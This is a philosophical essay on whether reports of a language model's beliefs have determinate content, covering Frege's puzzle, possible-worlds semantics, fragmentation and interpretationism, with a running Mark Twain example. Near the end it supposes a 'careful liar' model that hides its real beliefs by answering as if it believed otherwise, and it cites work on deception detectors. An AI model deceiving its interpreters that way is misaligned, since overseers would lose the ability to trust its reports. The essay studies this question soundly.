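# Whether reports of a language model's beliefs have determinate content

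## What a belief report says and when it is determinate

An attitude report is a sentence that says someone or something believes, wants, knows or claims something, such as "Galileo believes that the earth moves." People use these reports mostly to explain what others have done or predict what they will do next, and they now use them about chatbots too. For example, a user complains that the assistant thinks it is still last year. A safety researcher asks whether a model lied, and the question makes sense only if the model believed something other than what it told the user. Philosophers and computer scientists argue about whether such reports are true. A more basic question is whether reports about a language model have a definite enough meaning to be true or false.

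One invented example is enough for most purposes. M is an ordinary chat model, and the report is "M believes that Mark Twain was born in Missouri". Mark Twain was the pen name of Samuel Clemens, who was born in Florida, Missouri, in 1835.

### The parts of the report

The report has a subject ("M"), an attitude verb ("believes") and a complement clause (the part after "that"). In 1892 the logician Gottlob Frege proposed what is still the dominant account of how these parts fit together, which McKinsey (1999) calls the "relation theory" in *The Semantics of Belief Ascriptions*. On this account, "S believes that p" is true if the subject stands in the relation of believing to the proposition that the sentence p expresses. McKinsey rejects the theory, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* lists several others who doubt that "that"-clauses pick out propositions.

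A proposition is something that can be true or false and that different people can believe. Galileo would have put his belief in Italian, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that an English speaker who agrees with him believes the same thing, and that it is true under the same conditions whichever sentence expresses it. The verb in a report specifies how the subject is related to the proposition. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is satisfied only if the world comes to fit it. So "M believes that Twain was born in Missouri" and "M wishes that Twain had been born in Missouri" require very different things of M, even though they share a proposition.

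Two technical terms make "proposition" more exact. The extension of an expression is what it picks out in one world. In the actual world the extension of "Mark Twain" is a man, the extension of "was born in Missouri" is the set of everything born there, and the extension of the whole sentence is a truth value, in this case true. The intension is the function that gives the expression's extension in every possible world, a possible world being a complete way things could have gone. Clemens's parents moved from Tennessee a few months before his birth. In a world where they stayed put, the sentence comes out false. Its intension therefore amounts to a set of worlds:

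{w : Mark Twain was born in Missouri in w}

Two expressions can have the same extension but different intensions. "Mark Twain" and "the author of *Huckleberry Finn*" both refer to Twain in the actual world, but in a world where somebody else wrote the book, the description refers to that other person. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" have the same extension and the same intension, at least on the usual modern view of names. Clemens might never have taken a pen name, but there is no world in which the two names, as we use them, refer to different people.

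### Swapping the names

That makes trouble for belief reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* sets out the difficulty, known as Frege's puzzle, with Lois Lane, who accepts "Superman is strong" and rejects "Clark Kent is strong" without knowing that these are one man. Suppose M is in a similar position. It reliably answers yes when users ask whether Mark Twain was born in Missouri, and no when they ask about Samuel Clemens, and it never connects the two. (A large current model would hardly slip on so famous a writer. An obscure novelist with a pen name would serve as well.) Compare:

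1. M believes that Mark Twain was born in Missouri.
2. M believes that Samuel Clemens was born in Missouri.

The first looks true and the second looks false, though they differ only in which of the man's two names they contain. Outside a belief report, swapping one name for the other doesn't change whether a sentence is true.

The encyclopedia uses two principles to explain the problem with accepting the second report as true, however odd it sounds. The first, which Saul Kripke called Disquotation, holds that anyone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. Its converse holds that anyone who denies a sentence or withholds acceptance, under the same conditions, does not believe what it expresses. Under these principles, M's yes about Twain makes the first report true, and its no about Clemens makes the second false. But if swapping the names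 preserves truth, the first report entails the second, so anyone who calls the first true and the second false contradicts themselves. Dropping the converse principle does not help much. M also accepts "Samuel Clemens was not born in Missouri", so if the names can be swapped, M believes both a proposition and its negation. That is a harsh judgment of a subject that has only failed to learn that two names refer to the same person.

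Frege concluded that a name in a belief report contributes its sense, the way it presents its bearer. Kripke suspected that the practice of reporting attitudes was itself at fault. If he was right, the practice sometimes breaks down even for human believers, and the same problem arises for M. M also raises a separate problem, because the principles assume a subject that can sincerely accept a sentence, and whether M can do that is part of what is in dispute.

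### What M is

A language model is a large network of simple computing units whose connections carry numerical weights. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), developers first adjust the weights using an enormous body of text so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), then train it further on example conversations and human preferences. After that the weights normally stay fixed. When a user types a question, the network turns it into a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

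We can look for a belief of M's in its weights or in its activations. The weights last and are the same for every user. The activations are temporary and depend on the input, so "Where was Mark Twain born?" and "Where was Samuel Clemens born?" produce different ones. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the activations, rather than the printed words, represent the world. Conversations also don't match up neatly with machines. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that one processor can serve many conversations at once, and successive turns of a single conversation may run in different data centres.

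### What the words mean and what makes them true of M

Semantics explains what the report means, that is, what M has to be like for the report to be true. Metasemantics explains what makes a word or an internal state have the content it has. People debating language models often confuse the two.

People can agree on what a belief report means but disagree about what M's states represent, or the reverse. Suppose two critics agree that the report is true if and only if M has a belief with the content that Twain was born in Missouri. One thinks M's states are about Twain because M learned the name from people who used it for him, through a chain of use going back to him. The other thinks M's states are at best about patterns in text. Now suppose two other people agree on every fact about M's states and what they represent, but disagree about whether "M believes that Samuel Clemens was born in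 Missouri" follows from those facts. Their disagreement is about semantics, so studying M's activations won't settle it. Millière and Buckner find that much of the argument over whether models mean anything depends on metasemantic commitments, which also determine what evidence counts.

### What determinacy requires

An admissible interpretation of M is an assignment of attitudes and contents that fits all the facts that could count for or against it. "All the facts" includes those nobody has collected, such as the answers M would give to questions nobody will ask. A report is determinate if it has the same truth value on every admissible interpretation. Writing A for the set of such interpretations:

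- the report is determinately true if it is true on every interpretation in A;
- it is determinately false if it is false on every interpretation in A;
- otherwise it is indeterminate.

Logicians call this method supervaluation. It makes "either M believes that Twain was born in Missouri or it does not" determinately true even when neither half is determinately true, because every admissible interpretation makes one half true. If sceptics about machine belief are right and M has no beliefs, the report that M believes this is determinately false, because it is false on every admissible interpretation.

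*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, applies to AI agents an old worry of the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson that more than one interpretation may be admissible. Suppose that a system has beliefs if it is best interpreted as having them, and that the interpreter must make it as rational as possible. Several incompatible sets of attitudes may then meet every constraint equally well. The abstract does not exhibit two such sets for any real system, so it establishes only a risk.

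Even where indeterminacy is a real risk, it may affect only some reports. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of someone who arrives at the office and says she left her keycard at home. There may be no deeper truth about whether she believes it is on the bed, in the bedroom or in a coat pocket. But "she believes that she left it at home" can be true on every sensible interpretation, while "she believes that she left it on the bed" is true on some and false on others. A coarse report of a fuzzy state can therefore be determinate when a finer one is not, so each report has to be assessed separately.

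Indeterminacy is different from ignorance. If nobody has asked M about Twain, we may not know what it believes, but asking may settle the matter. A belief report is indeterminate when its content would remain unsettled even if we knew all the facts. *Does the indeterminacy of reference rest on a mistake?* describes a radical version, on which there is no fact of the matter as to whether "London" refers to the English city or to a dormant volcano in Africa. That thesis would apply to human speech as much as to M's, so it would give no reason to think M's beliefs are less determinate than a person's. The failures worth looking for are therefore the ones that affect models but mostly don't affect people.

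Indeterminacy also differs from vagueness about how strong a degree of belief must be to count as belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 16 differently worded prompts about each of 500 cases in each of three fields, one of which was screening patients for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a single number between 0 and 1, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict held-back answers. For highly capable models it could, and the predictions ranked pairs of outcomes correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

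Suppose M's number for Twain's birth in Missouri is 0.8. English has no exact threshold for belief, so it is unclear whether M believes this or only leans that way, just as it would be for a person who is 80 per cent sure. It is better to hold the threshold fixed and ask whether interpretations still differ. Treating every possible threshold as a separate interpretation, as philosophers do with "bald" and "tall", would make borderline confidence look like a problem about content. The experiment alone cannot show whether interpretations differ at a fixed threshold, because the researchers chose the proposition for each case in advance and measured how strongly the model's answers favoured it.

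### Four places where it can fail

**The subject.** "M" might name the weights, one conversation, the character M plays in it, or something else, and a report true of one may be false of another. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers on a given case came from which stretch the model had produced. Suppose M concludes in one conversation that the answer is Missouri, and in another that it is Tennessee. The report that M believes the answer is Missouri is true of the first conversation and false of the second, and someone who says "M" without meaning either one has not specified which conversation the report is about.

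**The attitude.** A user tells M to play a Missouri tour guide, and M says that Twain was born in the state. M may believe this, or it may only be saying what a guide would say. Smith and colleagues argue that such cases are hard to label because a model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs. An observer can assume that a dog wants food and infer its beliefs from what it does. A model that only converses does little else that an observer could compare with what it says. Much of this uncertainty is ignorance that better experiments could reduce, though Smith and colleagues allow that current models' beliefs and goals may be underdetermined. Goldstein and Levinstein mention, but do not examine, the more drastic possibility that models differ so much from familiar minds that there is no determinate fact about how concepts like belief apply to them.

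**The content.** Even if M has a belief, and the believer is M in this conversation, the belief could be either that Twain was born in Missouri or that reliable texts say he was. Either belief would lead M to answer yes when asked whether Twain was born in Missouri. Asking M whether all the texts could be wrong might distinguish the two. If no question and no fact about M's workings or history could distinguish them, both interpretations are admissible, and the report that M believes Twain was born in Missouri is true on one and false on the other.

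**The reading.** A belief report can also be unclear because the sentence has more than one reading, even if nothing is wrong with M. In the earlier example, M says yes to "Mark Twain" and no to "Samuel Clemens". The report "M believes that Samuel Clemens was born in Missouri" is false on an opaque reading, where the words of the complement clause reflect how M thinks of the man. It is true on a de re reading, where it means that M believes of that man, under whatever name, that he was born in Missouri. Speakers can usually resolve the ambiguity by saying which reading they meant.

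## The possible-worlds rule for "believes"

If the content of a sentence is a set of possible worlds, we can represent a whole state of belief by a set of worlds too, namely those compatible with everything the subject believes. The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka built a rule for attitude reports on this idea in the 1960s, and linguistics courses still teach it. Write Dox(x, w) for the belief worlds that subject x has in world w. Then:

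"x believes that p" is true at w if and only if p is true at every world in Dox(x, w).

The rule includes w because M would have had different beliefs if its developers had trained it on different text. In set notation, the rule requires Dox(x, w) ⊆ p, meaning that p is true in every belief world. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include a question about what would go wrong if the two sets had to be identical. M could then hardly believe two things at once. If M believed that Twain was born in Missouri and that he piloted riverboats, its belief worlds would be only some of the worlds where he was born in Missouri, so the report that M believes he was born in Missouri would be false.

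### Four worlds

Take just two facts, that Twain was born in Missouri (b) and that he was a riverboat pilot (r). They give four worlds:

- w1: b and r
- w2: b and not r
- w3: not b and r
- w4: neither

Both facts are true of the real Twain, so w1 stands for the actual world. Suppose M's belief worlds are w1 and w2. Then M believes b, because b is true at both. M believes neither r nor its negation, because r is true at only one of them, so M has no opinion about the riverboats.

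Suppose all the facts about M leave two interpretations admissible. M's belief worlds are w1 and w2 on one interpretation, and w1 and w3 on the other.

| Report | Dox = {w1, w2} | Dox = {w1, w3} | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| M believes b | true | false | indeterminate |
| M believes r | false | true | indeterminate |
| M believes that b or r | true | true | determinately true |
| M believes that b and r | false | false | determinately false |
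| M believes that not b | false | false | determinately false |

The third report is determinately true because "b or r" fails only at w4, which is in neither set. More generally, "M believes that p" is determinately true if and only if p is true at every world in at least one admissible set. Here those worlds are w1, w2 and w3, so "b or r" is the strongest proposition that M determinately believes. The last row matters in practice because it shows that M determinately does not believe Twain was born outside Missouri, even though it is unsettled whether M believes he was born there.

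"M believes that b or r" differs from "M believes b or M believes r". Both are determinately true in the table, since on each interpretation M has one of the two beliefs. But suppose we add a third admissible interpretation, on which M's belief worlds are w1, w2 and w3. On this interpretation M believes that b or r without believing b or believing r, so the first report stays determinately true while the second becomes indeterminate.

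### Believing too much

The rule has some unwelcome consequences. If all of M's belief worlds are p-worlds, and all p-worlds are q-worlds, then all of M's belief worlds are q-worlds, so M believes everything that its beliefs entail. M also believes every necessary truth, because a necessary truth holds at every world. Philosophers call these two results the problem of logical omniscience. The rule also implies that swapping clauses that are true at exactly the same worlds, such as "Mark Twain was born in Missouri" and "Samuel Clemens was born in Missouri", never changes the truth value of a belief report. Frege's senses would distinguish the two names, and Lederman (2022), in *Fregeanism, sententialism, and scope*, builds a formal semantics around such senses.

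Suppose a language model proves a new theorem in 2026. A mathematical theorem is true in every possible world, so it was true at all the model's belief worlds before the model started work. By the rule, the model already believed the theorem. So did every mathematician who had tried and failed to prove it, and every chatbot that would have called it false. The report "the model believed the theorem last week" is determinately true, since no choice of belief worlds could make it false. But because the report would be true whatever the model was like, it gives no information about the model.

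This also causes trouble for explaining behaviour. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine that Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, the answer is on a note that Moriarty has left within easy reach. It is reasonable for Watson to look. But standard Bayesian decision theory, which puts probabilities on the worlds instead of just dividing them, gives probability 1 to every logical truth. On this theory, Watson is already certain of the answer, so looking at the note is a waste of effort. Likewise, a model would gain nothing by running code to check its arithmetic.

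Elga and Rayo show that if a subject must believe the obvious consequences of what it believes, it must believe unobvious ones too, so the requirement cannot be restricted to obvious consequences. A long proof is a chain of sentences A1, A2, ..., An in which each obviously entails the next. Suppose that, within a single state of belief, a subject must never be less confident of a sentence than of one that obviously entails it. Then its confidence cannot fall at any step, and it must be at least as confident of An as of A1, even if nobody could see at a glance that A1 entails An.

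Another defence is that we misreport what people are ignorant of. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, describes walking around in a T-shirt and saying "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit". He knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature. He doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works, so his ignorance is about words. Similarly, M might know where the man was born but not know that "Samuel Clemens" is a name for him.

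Schwarz thinks this explains some cases but not the hard ones. When he makes a chess move that lets his opponent mate in two, he already knows how every piece can move. Someone who explains the mate to him tells him nothing new about chess or words, because he had the information and failed to put it together. A model that proves a theorem from axioms it could already recite looks much more like the chess player than like the man in the T-shirt.

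Even for names, the appeal to ignorance about words faces an argument by the philosopher Scott Soames, which Stern reconstructs in *Doxastic Semantics and Ways of Believing* with the ancients and the planet Venus as the example. The same argument can be applied to M. It is hard to deny that M believes that "Mark Twain" refers to Mark Twain and that "Samuel Clemens" refers to Samuel Clemens. Since the two names have the same intension, M also believes that "Mark Twain" refers to Twain and "Samuel Clemens" refers to Twain. In every world where that is so, there is someone to whom both names refer. So by the rule, M believes that the names share a bearer, which is what it has failed to work out. A defender has to reject the first step or change the rule.

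Stern keeps sets of worlds as contents but changes the rule so that the context of the report affects which worlds count as the subject's belief worlds. He also gives a case that doesn't depend on two names for one person. Max believes that Goldbach's conjecture is true because a brilliant friend told him so, but he has no idea what it says. The conjecture says that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. On a widely held view, a sentence and the statement that the sentence is true hold in exactly the same worlds. If so, the rule gives Max a belief about even numbers that he plainly lacks. Language models must often be in Max's position, because they have read that a result holds but can't state it.

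### Contradictory answers

The problem is worse when M contradicts itself. Suppose one user asks whether Twain was born in Missouri, and M says yes. Another user remarks that Twain was of course born in Tennessee, and M agrees, adding that he was not born in Missouri. If we count both answers as things M believes, every belief world must be both a b-world and a not-b-world. There are no such worlds, so Dox is empty.

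An empty set is contained in every set, so by the rule M believes that Twain was born in Missouri, that he was born on the moon, and that he never existed. Every report that M believes something is true, and every report that it doesn't is false. An interpreter might reject an empty set of belief worlds but still require an interpretation to fit both answers. Then no interpretation is admissible, and the test for determinacy no longer works. Because there are no admissible interpretations, any report is trivially true on all of them, and also trivially false on all of them.

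One response is to be more cautious about inferring beliefs from answers. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same decision in three equivalent forms. A model might be told to act if the probability of an event was above one third, that missing the event would be penalised twice as much as a false alarm, or that it could take a bet that gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. A model that maximises its expected score will act at the same level of confidence in all three. Weaker models often needed more confidence to bet, so they could act on a probability in one prompt and refuse the matching bet in another. The strongest models mostly lacked this discrepancy, and Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker ones can have a single degree of belief, which they convert into action on different scales under different prompts.

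That helps when a model's answers vary around a middling confidence, but not when M's answer is consistently a firm yes to one wording and a firm no to another.

### Dividing the believer into fragments

David Lewis in 1982 and Robert Stalnaker in 1984 proposed that a believer can have several separate bodies of information, or fragments, each consistent in itself and each guiding behaviour in different circumstances. (Lewis took a similar line on inconsistent stories. In *Truth in Fiction* he warns that everything comes out true in them unless we first extract consistent parts.) The rule then gets an extra parameter:

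"x believes that p" is true at w relative to fragment f if and only if p is true at every world in Dox(x, w, f).

Elga and Rayo give the example of two people trying to complete an English word that ends in "MT". Both can spell "dreamt", and both would say yes if asked whether it is an English word ending in those letters, but only one of them solves the puzzle. Elga and Rayo use a table that pairs conditions with probability functions to describe the person who is stuck. She has access to the fact that "dreamt" is a word with that spelling when somebody has just mentioned the word, but not otherwise. In each condition, she acts sensibly given the information she can access.

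M's table has one row for the plain question, where its belief worlds are w1 and w2, and another for the remark about Tennessee, where they are w3 and w4. Neither set is empty, so the rule no longer implies that M believes every proposition. "M believes b" is true relative to the first fragment and false relative to the second. "M believes that b and not b" is false relative to both.

The report "M believes b" doesn't mention a fragment. If it means that M believes b in *some* fragment, then "M believes b" and "M believes that not b" are both true, and we can no longer infer from two of M's beliefs that it believes their conjunction. If it means *every* fragment, both reports are false. Perhaps most often the speaker has a particular circumstance in mind, as someone who says "it's raining" has a place in mind. A user who wants to know what M will tell a pupil doing homework means the fragment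 that guides answers to plain questions, and her report is determinately true. If nothing about her purpose picks out a fragment, her report is indeterminate, even if everything about M is settled. Elga and Rayo also allow a row of the table to contain several probability functions, so a report can be indeterminate even when the speaker has specified the fragment.

A serious worry is that fragments are too easy to posit. If M gets a new fragment for every prompt, no pattern of answers could count against the theory, but the table would only list what M says. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that in the cases where philosophers usually invoke fragments, talk of them doesn't pick out anything psychological. Elga and Rayo don't claim that it picks out parts of the mind. They want conditions fine enough to capture a subject's sensible dispositions and coarse enough to describe them systematically.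 But two tables could meet both requirements equally well and attribute different beliefs to M, so using fragments to remove contradictions would introduce some indeterminacy.

Experiments can limit how many fragments we need to posit. Smolin and Wilder's predictions did not detectably improve when they allowed each case two hidden numbers instead of one, so at least across their 16 prompts, they had no need to split the models' beliefs in two. Splitting beliefs by conversation has more support. A model's answers after one stretch of reasoning helped predict its answers after a different stretch on the same case, but answers that followed the same stretch were generally better predictors, sometimes much better.

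Fragments help less with the theorem. It is true in every world, so it is true throughout every fragment, and by the rule the model still believed it beforehand. Stalnaker's followers therefore add the point about words, that the model lacked the information that a certain sentence expresses a truth. They must then reject the view that makes trouble for Max and say that the sentence could have been false, because its words could have meant something else. Schwarz also objects that fragments are too crude a picture. People can typically put together two or three facts but not seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this.

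### Coherence as something a believer owes

The rule can be defended as a norm for believers rather than a description of them, but only if norms of rationality apply to M. On this defence, a rational subject *ought* to be consistent and to accept what follows from its beliefs, and M, like us, falls short. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a toaster isn't irrational, because norms of rationality don't apply to it.

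Hofweber and colleagues argue that the norms do not generally apply to a model that has only learned to predict text. A false belief is defective in a way that imagining something false is not. The internal states of a purely predictive model are supposed to help it match its training data, so they are not defective if a false picture of the world does that best. The data also contradict themselves, so a model that captured them faithfully would be incoherent too. Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that such states represent the world, but they deny that the states are beliefs. Training that rewards truthful answers can change this, because the states are then supposed to be true, and contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. M is a chat model, so if its developers rewarded truthfulness, the norm of coherence applies to it. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters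 may be rewarding whatever they take to be true, and they leave open how close a connection to truth a belief needs.

They also define a degree of belief that doesn't have coherence built in. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might assent (as) and all the ways it might dissent (ds). Evasions are left out, and the model's credence in p is:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

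Suppose M assents to "Twain was born in Missouri" with probability 0.6, dissents with probability 0.2 and otherwise changes the subject. Its credence is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Suppose also that M assents to the negation with probability 0.5 and dissents with probability 0.3, which gives a credence of 0.625. The two credences add up to 1.375, but they should add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues would say that M has these credences but ought not to have them.

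A theorem by the philosopher James Joyce explains why it ought not to. We can score credences by adding up the squares of their distances from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, so that lower is better. M scores about 0.45 if Twain was born in Missouri and 0.70 if he wasn't. If its credences had been 0.5625 and 0.4375, which add up to 1, it would have scored about 0.38 and 0.63, which is better in both cases. Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones score better however the facts turn out. So anything that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent.

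I don't think this rescues Hintikka's rule as an account of what reports mean.

A norm can make it true that the model should have believed its theorem last week, but the report was that it *did* believe it. If M gives contradictory answers, the norm requires it to abandon one of them but doesn't settle what M believes in the meantime. The definition of credence also doesn't fit the view that propositions are sets of worlds. Asking M "Is it the case that p?" requires putting p into words, and M may assent when the wording uses "Mark Twain" and dissent when it uses "Samuel Clemens". If p is a set of worlds, it then has two credences, and the definition provides no way to choose between them.

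It is also hard to tell whether a model meets the norm. If M gives inconsistent answers, it may be irrational, or it may have accurately learned inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that researchers would have to train a model from scratch on text whose coherence they control. They report that Hase and colleagues (2024) did this in follow-up work with partly artificial data. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the data were, but when the researchers edited its beliefs, the results were far from ideal Bayesian revision.

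### No inner sentences required

The rule has many drawbacks, but it has a considerable advantage for language models because it doesn't require them to have any particular internal structure. A Stanford handout by Potts quotes Hintikka's basic assumption, from 1969, that attributing an attitude to someone involves a division of the possible worlds. The rule therefore requires only that something about M separate the possibilities M leaves open from those it rules out. M need not contain a sentence meaning that Twain was born in Missouri, or separate parts that stand for Twain and for Missouri. Failing to find such a sentence in M's weights would not show that the report is false.

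Closure under entailment seems plausible in simple cases. If M has ruled out every world where Twain was born outside Missouri, it has also ruled out every world where he was born in France. It doesn't need a second stored item about France, just as a map that puts a town in Missouri doesn't need a label saying the town isn't in Europe. The rule is harder to accept for consequences that take work to derive, because it counts M as believing the theorem just as it counts M as believing that Twain wasn't born in France.

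The rule also takes Dox(M, w) as given. It turns a set of belief worlds into truth values for reports, but it does not explain why M's belief worlds should be w1 and w2 rather than w1 and w3. Even if the rule is exact, "M believes that Twain was born in Missouri" stays indeterminate if nothing in M's training, workings or behaviour favours one set over the other.

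## What fixes the content of a model's beliefs

Something about M must make its belief worlds w1 and w2 rather than w1 and w3. In 1974 David Lewis set out the general problem using an imaginary man called Karl. We know everything about Karl as a physical system, but not what he believes, what he wants or what his words mean. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Lewis's statement of the task: "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." Philosophers call this radical interpretation. The name comes from Donald Davidson, whose 1973 version lets the interpreter use only facts about behaviour.

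Karl remains a thought experiment because nobody has a complete description of a person's brain, but M's developers can record every weight and activation and rerun M on any prompt. Chalmers therefore adds a version of the problem that starts from computational facts about a system, including its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and from relevant facts about its environment.

These versions can differ on what is determinate. Suppose two models would give the same answer to every question but compute their answers differently. Davidson's interpreter must attribute the same beliefs to both, while Lewis's may attribute different beliefs because of how they compute. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) favour behaviour, arguing that current methods of reading attitudes off a model's internal states are too fragile. This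 fragility is a reason to distrust the methods, but it doesn't show that the internal facts are irrelevant.

### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Davidson's approach leads to interpretationism, the view that a system has an attitude if and only if attributing it is part of the best explanation of the system's behaviour. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say that, roughly, a good explanation is simple enough and predicts accurately across a wide enough range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Gravity predicts an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does. By contrast, when someone buys a coffee, an explanation in terms of her cells would be enormously longer than "she wants coffee and believes that they sell it here", and not enough better to justify the length.

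Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under the new name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description recognisably fits Robespierre. The simplest explanation of the output is that GPT-4 intended the name to stand for him, though this leaves open what makes an invented name refer to anyone. The same hypothesis can be used to predict how GPT-4 would answer new questions about Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They also mention that many other explanations are possible. If several are equally good, interpretationism doesn't give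 a single answer about what GPT-4 believes or intends.

An interpreter also needs some standard of rationality because, as Wilder points out, any behaviour makes sense given sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. He recommends Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* on applying these ideas to models. He and his student Khurram Yamin tested models against an exact standard in simple decision problems. If a belief sums up all of an agent's information about a fact it is uncertain of, then once we know the belief, learning the fact should not help us predict what the agent will do. Strong models came close to meeting this condition, so for simple tasks, at least, attributing beliefs to them is more than a figure of speech.

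### What a state tracks and what it does

Other theories start with particular internal states and explain what each one represents. Information theories hold that a state represents what it reliably correlates with under suitable conditions. For example, some cells in the visual system fire when there is an edge at a certain angle, so on this view they represent edges at that angle. Use theories hold that what a state represents depends on its effects, so a state represents cats if it leads the system to talk about cats or look for them. Chalmers notes that information theories work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use theories handle those concepts better but often leave the content indeterminate, so philosophers increasingly combine the two.

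Goldstein and Levinstein survey how well models meet five conditions taken from theories of representation. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a feature off a model's internal activations, classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. So the activations carry information about the board. When the researchers edited the activations to match a different position, the model's moves changed accordingly, which shows that the model uses this information.

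The third condition is that the states take part in something like ordinary reasoning. The evidence for this is more mixed, because some researchers think that Othello-GPT picks its moves with thousands of narrow rules. The fourth is that relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent. Given the numerical codes for shades of red, GPT-3 could predict the codes for shades of blue. The last condition is selection, which training provides by keeping the weights that reduce error, much as evolution keeps traits that help animals survive. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models represent the world. They leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, because that also depends on how the models are disposed to act.

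Some state of M leads it to answer yes when asked whether Twain was born in Missouri. Twain was born only once, so nobody can check whether this state varies with his birthplace, as they could with an Othello board that changes from game to game. We have to ask instead what would have happened if he had been born in, say, Tennessee. People would have written that in books, and M would have learned a different answer. In that sense, M's state carries information about his birthplace. But it also carries information about the books, and more reliably, because if the books had been wrong, M would have repeated the mistake.

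Selection doesn't settle the content of a model's beliefs. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and these states helped their ancestors catch flies. Where the ancestors lived, such objects were usually flies, so it is hard to say whether evolution selected the states to detect flies or to detect small, dark, moving objects. Likewise, the books agreed with the fact that Twain was born in Missouri throughout M's training, so it is hard to say whether training selected M's state to track where Twain was born or what the books said.

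People who learned Twain's birthplace from a book are in the same position as M, and nobody thinks their belief is only about books. Their use of it shows that it is also about Twain, since they infer that his mother was in Missouri in November 1835 and accept that every biography could be wrong. If M reasons in the same way, its state works like a belief about Twain. So how a belief is used can often settle whether it is about Twain or about texts, even though information and selection cannot.

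### The same answer from opposite beliefs

M's "yes" is consistent with M believing that Twain was born in Missouri and aiming to say what is true, but also with M believing that he was not and aiming to say what is false. The trade-off argument is that an interpreter who knows neither M's beliefs nor its desires can change either attribution and still explain the answer by changing the other.

The interpreter cannot reverse all of M's answers, though. Suppose M says yes when asked whether Twain was born in Missouri, whether he was a riverboat pilot, and whether those two claims are either both true or both false. If M believed the opposite of each answer, it would believe that the first claim is false, that the second is false, and that exactly one is true. Those beliefs contradict one another, so an interpreter who must make M as rational as possible has to reject this interpretation.

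Suppose M is a more careful liar. It believes that the actual world is w3, where Twain was a pilot but was born elsewhere, and aims to talk exactly as it would if it believed the actual world was w1. It then says yes to all three questions, and its beliefs are consistent. An interpreter can attribute to a model any set of beliefs together with the aim of talking as if it believed something else, so consistency alone never rules out every liar.

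Decision theory makes the argument exact. Wilder cites a theorem of Leonard Savage's, which shows that an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected utility. To get the expected utility of an answer, multiply its value in each possible situation by the probability of that situation and add up the results. Suppose M gives Missouri a probability of 0.8, and a correct answer is worth 1 to it and a wrong one 0. Then:

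- "yes" is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- "no" is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

Now suppose instead that M gives Missouri a probability of only 0.2, but that a correct "yes" is worth 4 to it and a correct "no" only 0.25:

- "yes" is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8
- "no" is worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2

M prefers the same answer by the same margin, although on the second description it thinks Twain was probably born somewhere else. The method also works for bets and other actions. If we divide the probability of a situation by a number, we can multiply the values in that situation by the same number. Savage avoids this by assuming that an outcome, such as being right, is worth the same in every situation. But this assumption is about what the agent wants, which is part of what a radical interpreter is trying to find out.

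The best reply appeals to the principle of charity, on which an interpreter should attribute the beliefs that a rational subject would have, given its evidence. M's training text contains many statements that Twain was born in Missouri and very few that he wasn't. On the liar interpretation, M therefore rejects good evidence and then hides this for no apparent reason. M's training history also counts against the liar interpretation. If M's developers rewarded accurate answers, a model that aimed at falsehood would have done badly unless most of its beliefs were also false. Training may not settle whether M wants to say what is true or only what its raters will approve of, but this doesn't affect the report about Twain, because M believes he was born in Missouri either way.

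Causal links between M and Twain don't determine which interpretation is correct, since M is thinking about Twain and Missouri on both. The interpretations differ only on whether M accepts or rejects that thought.

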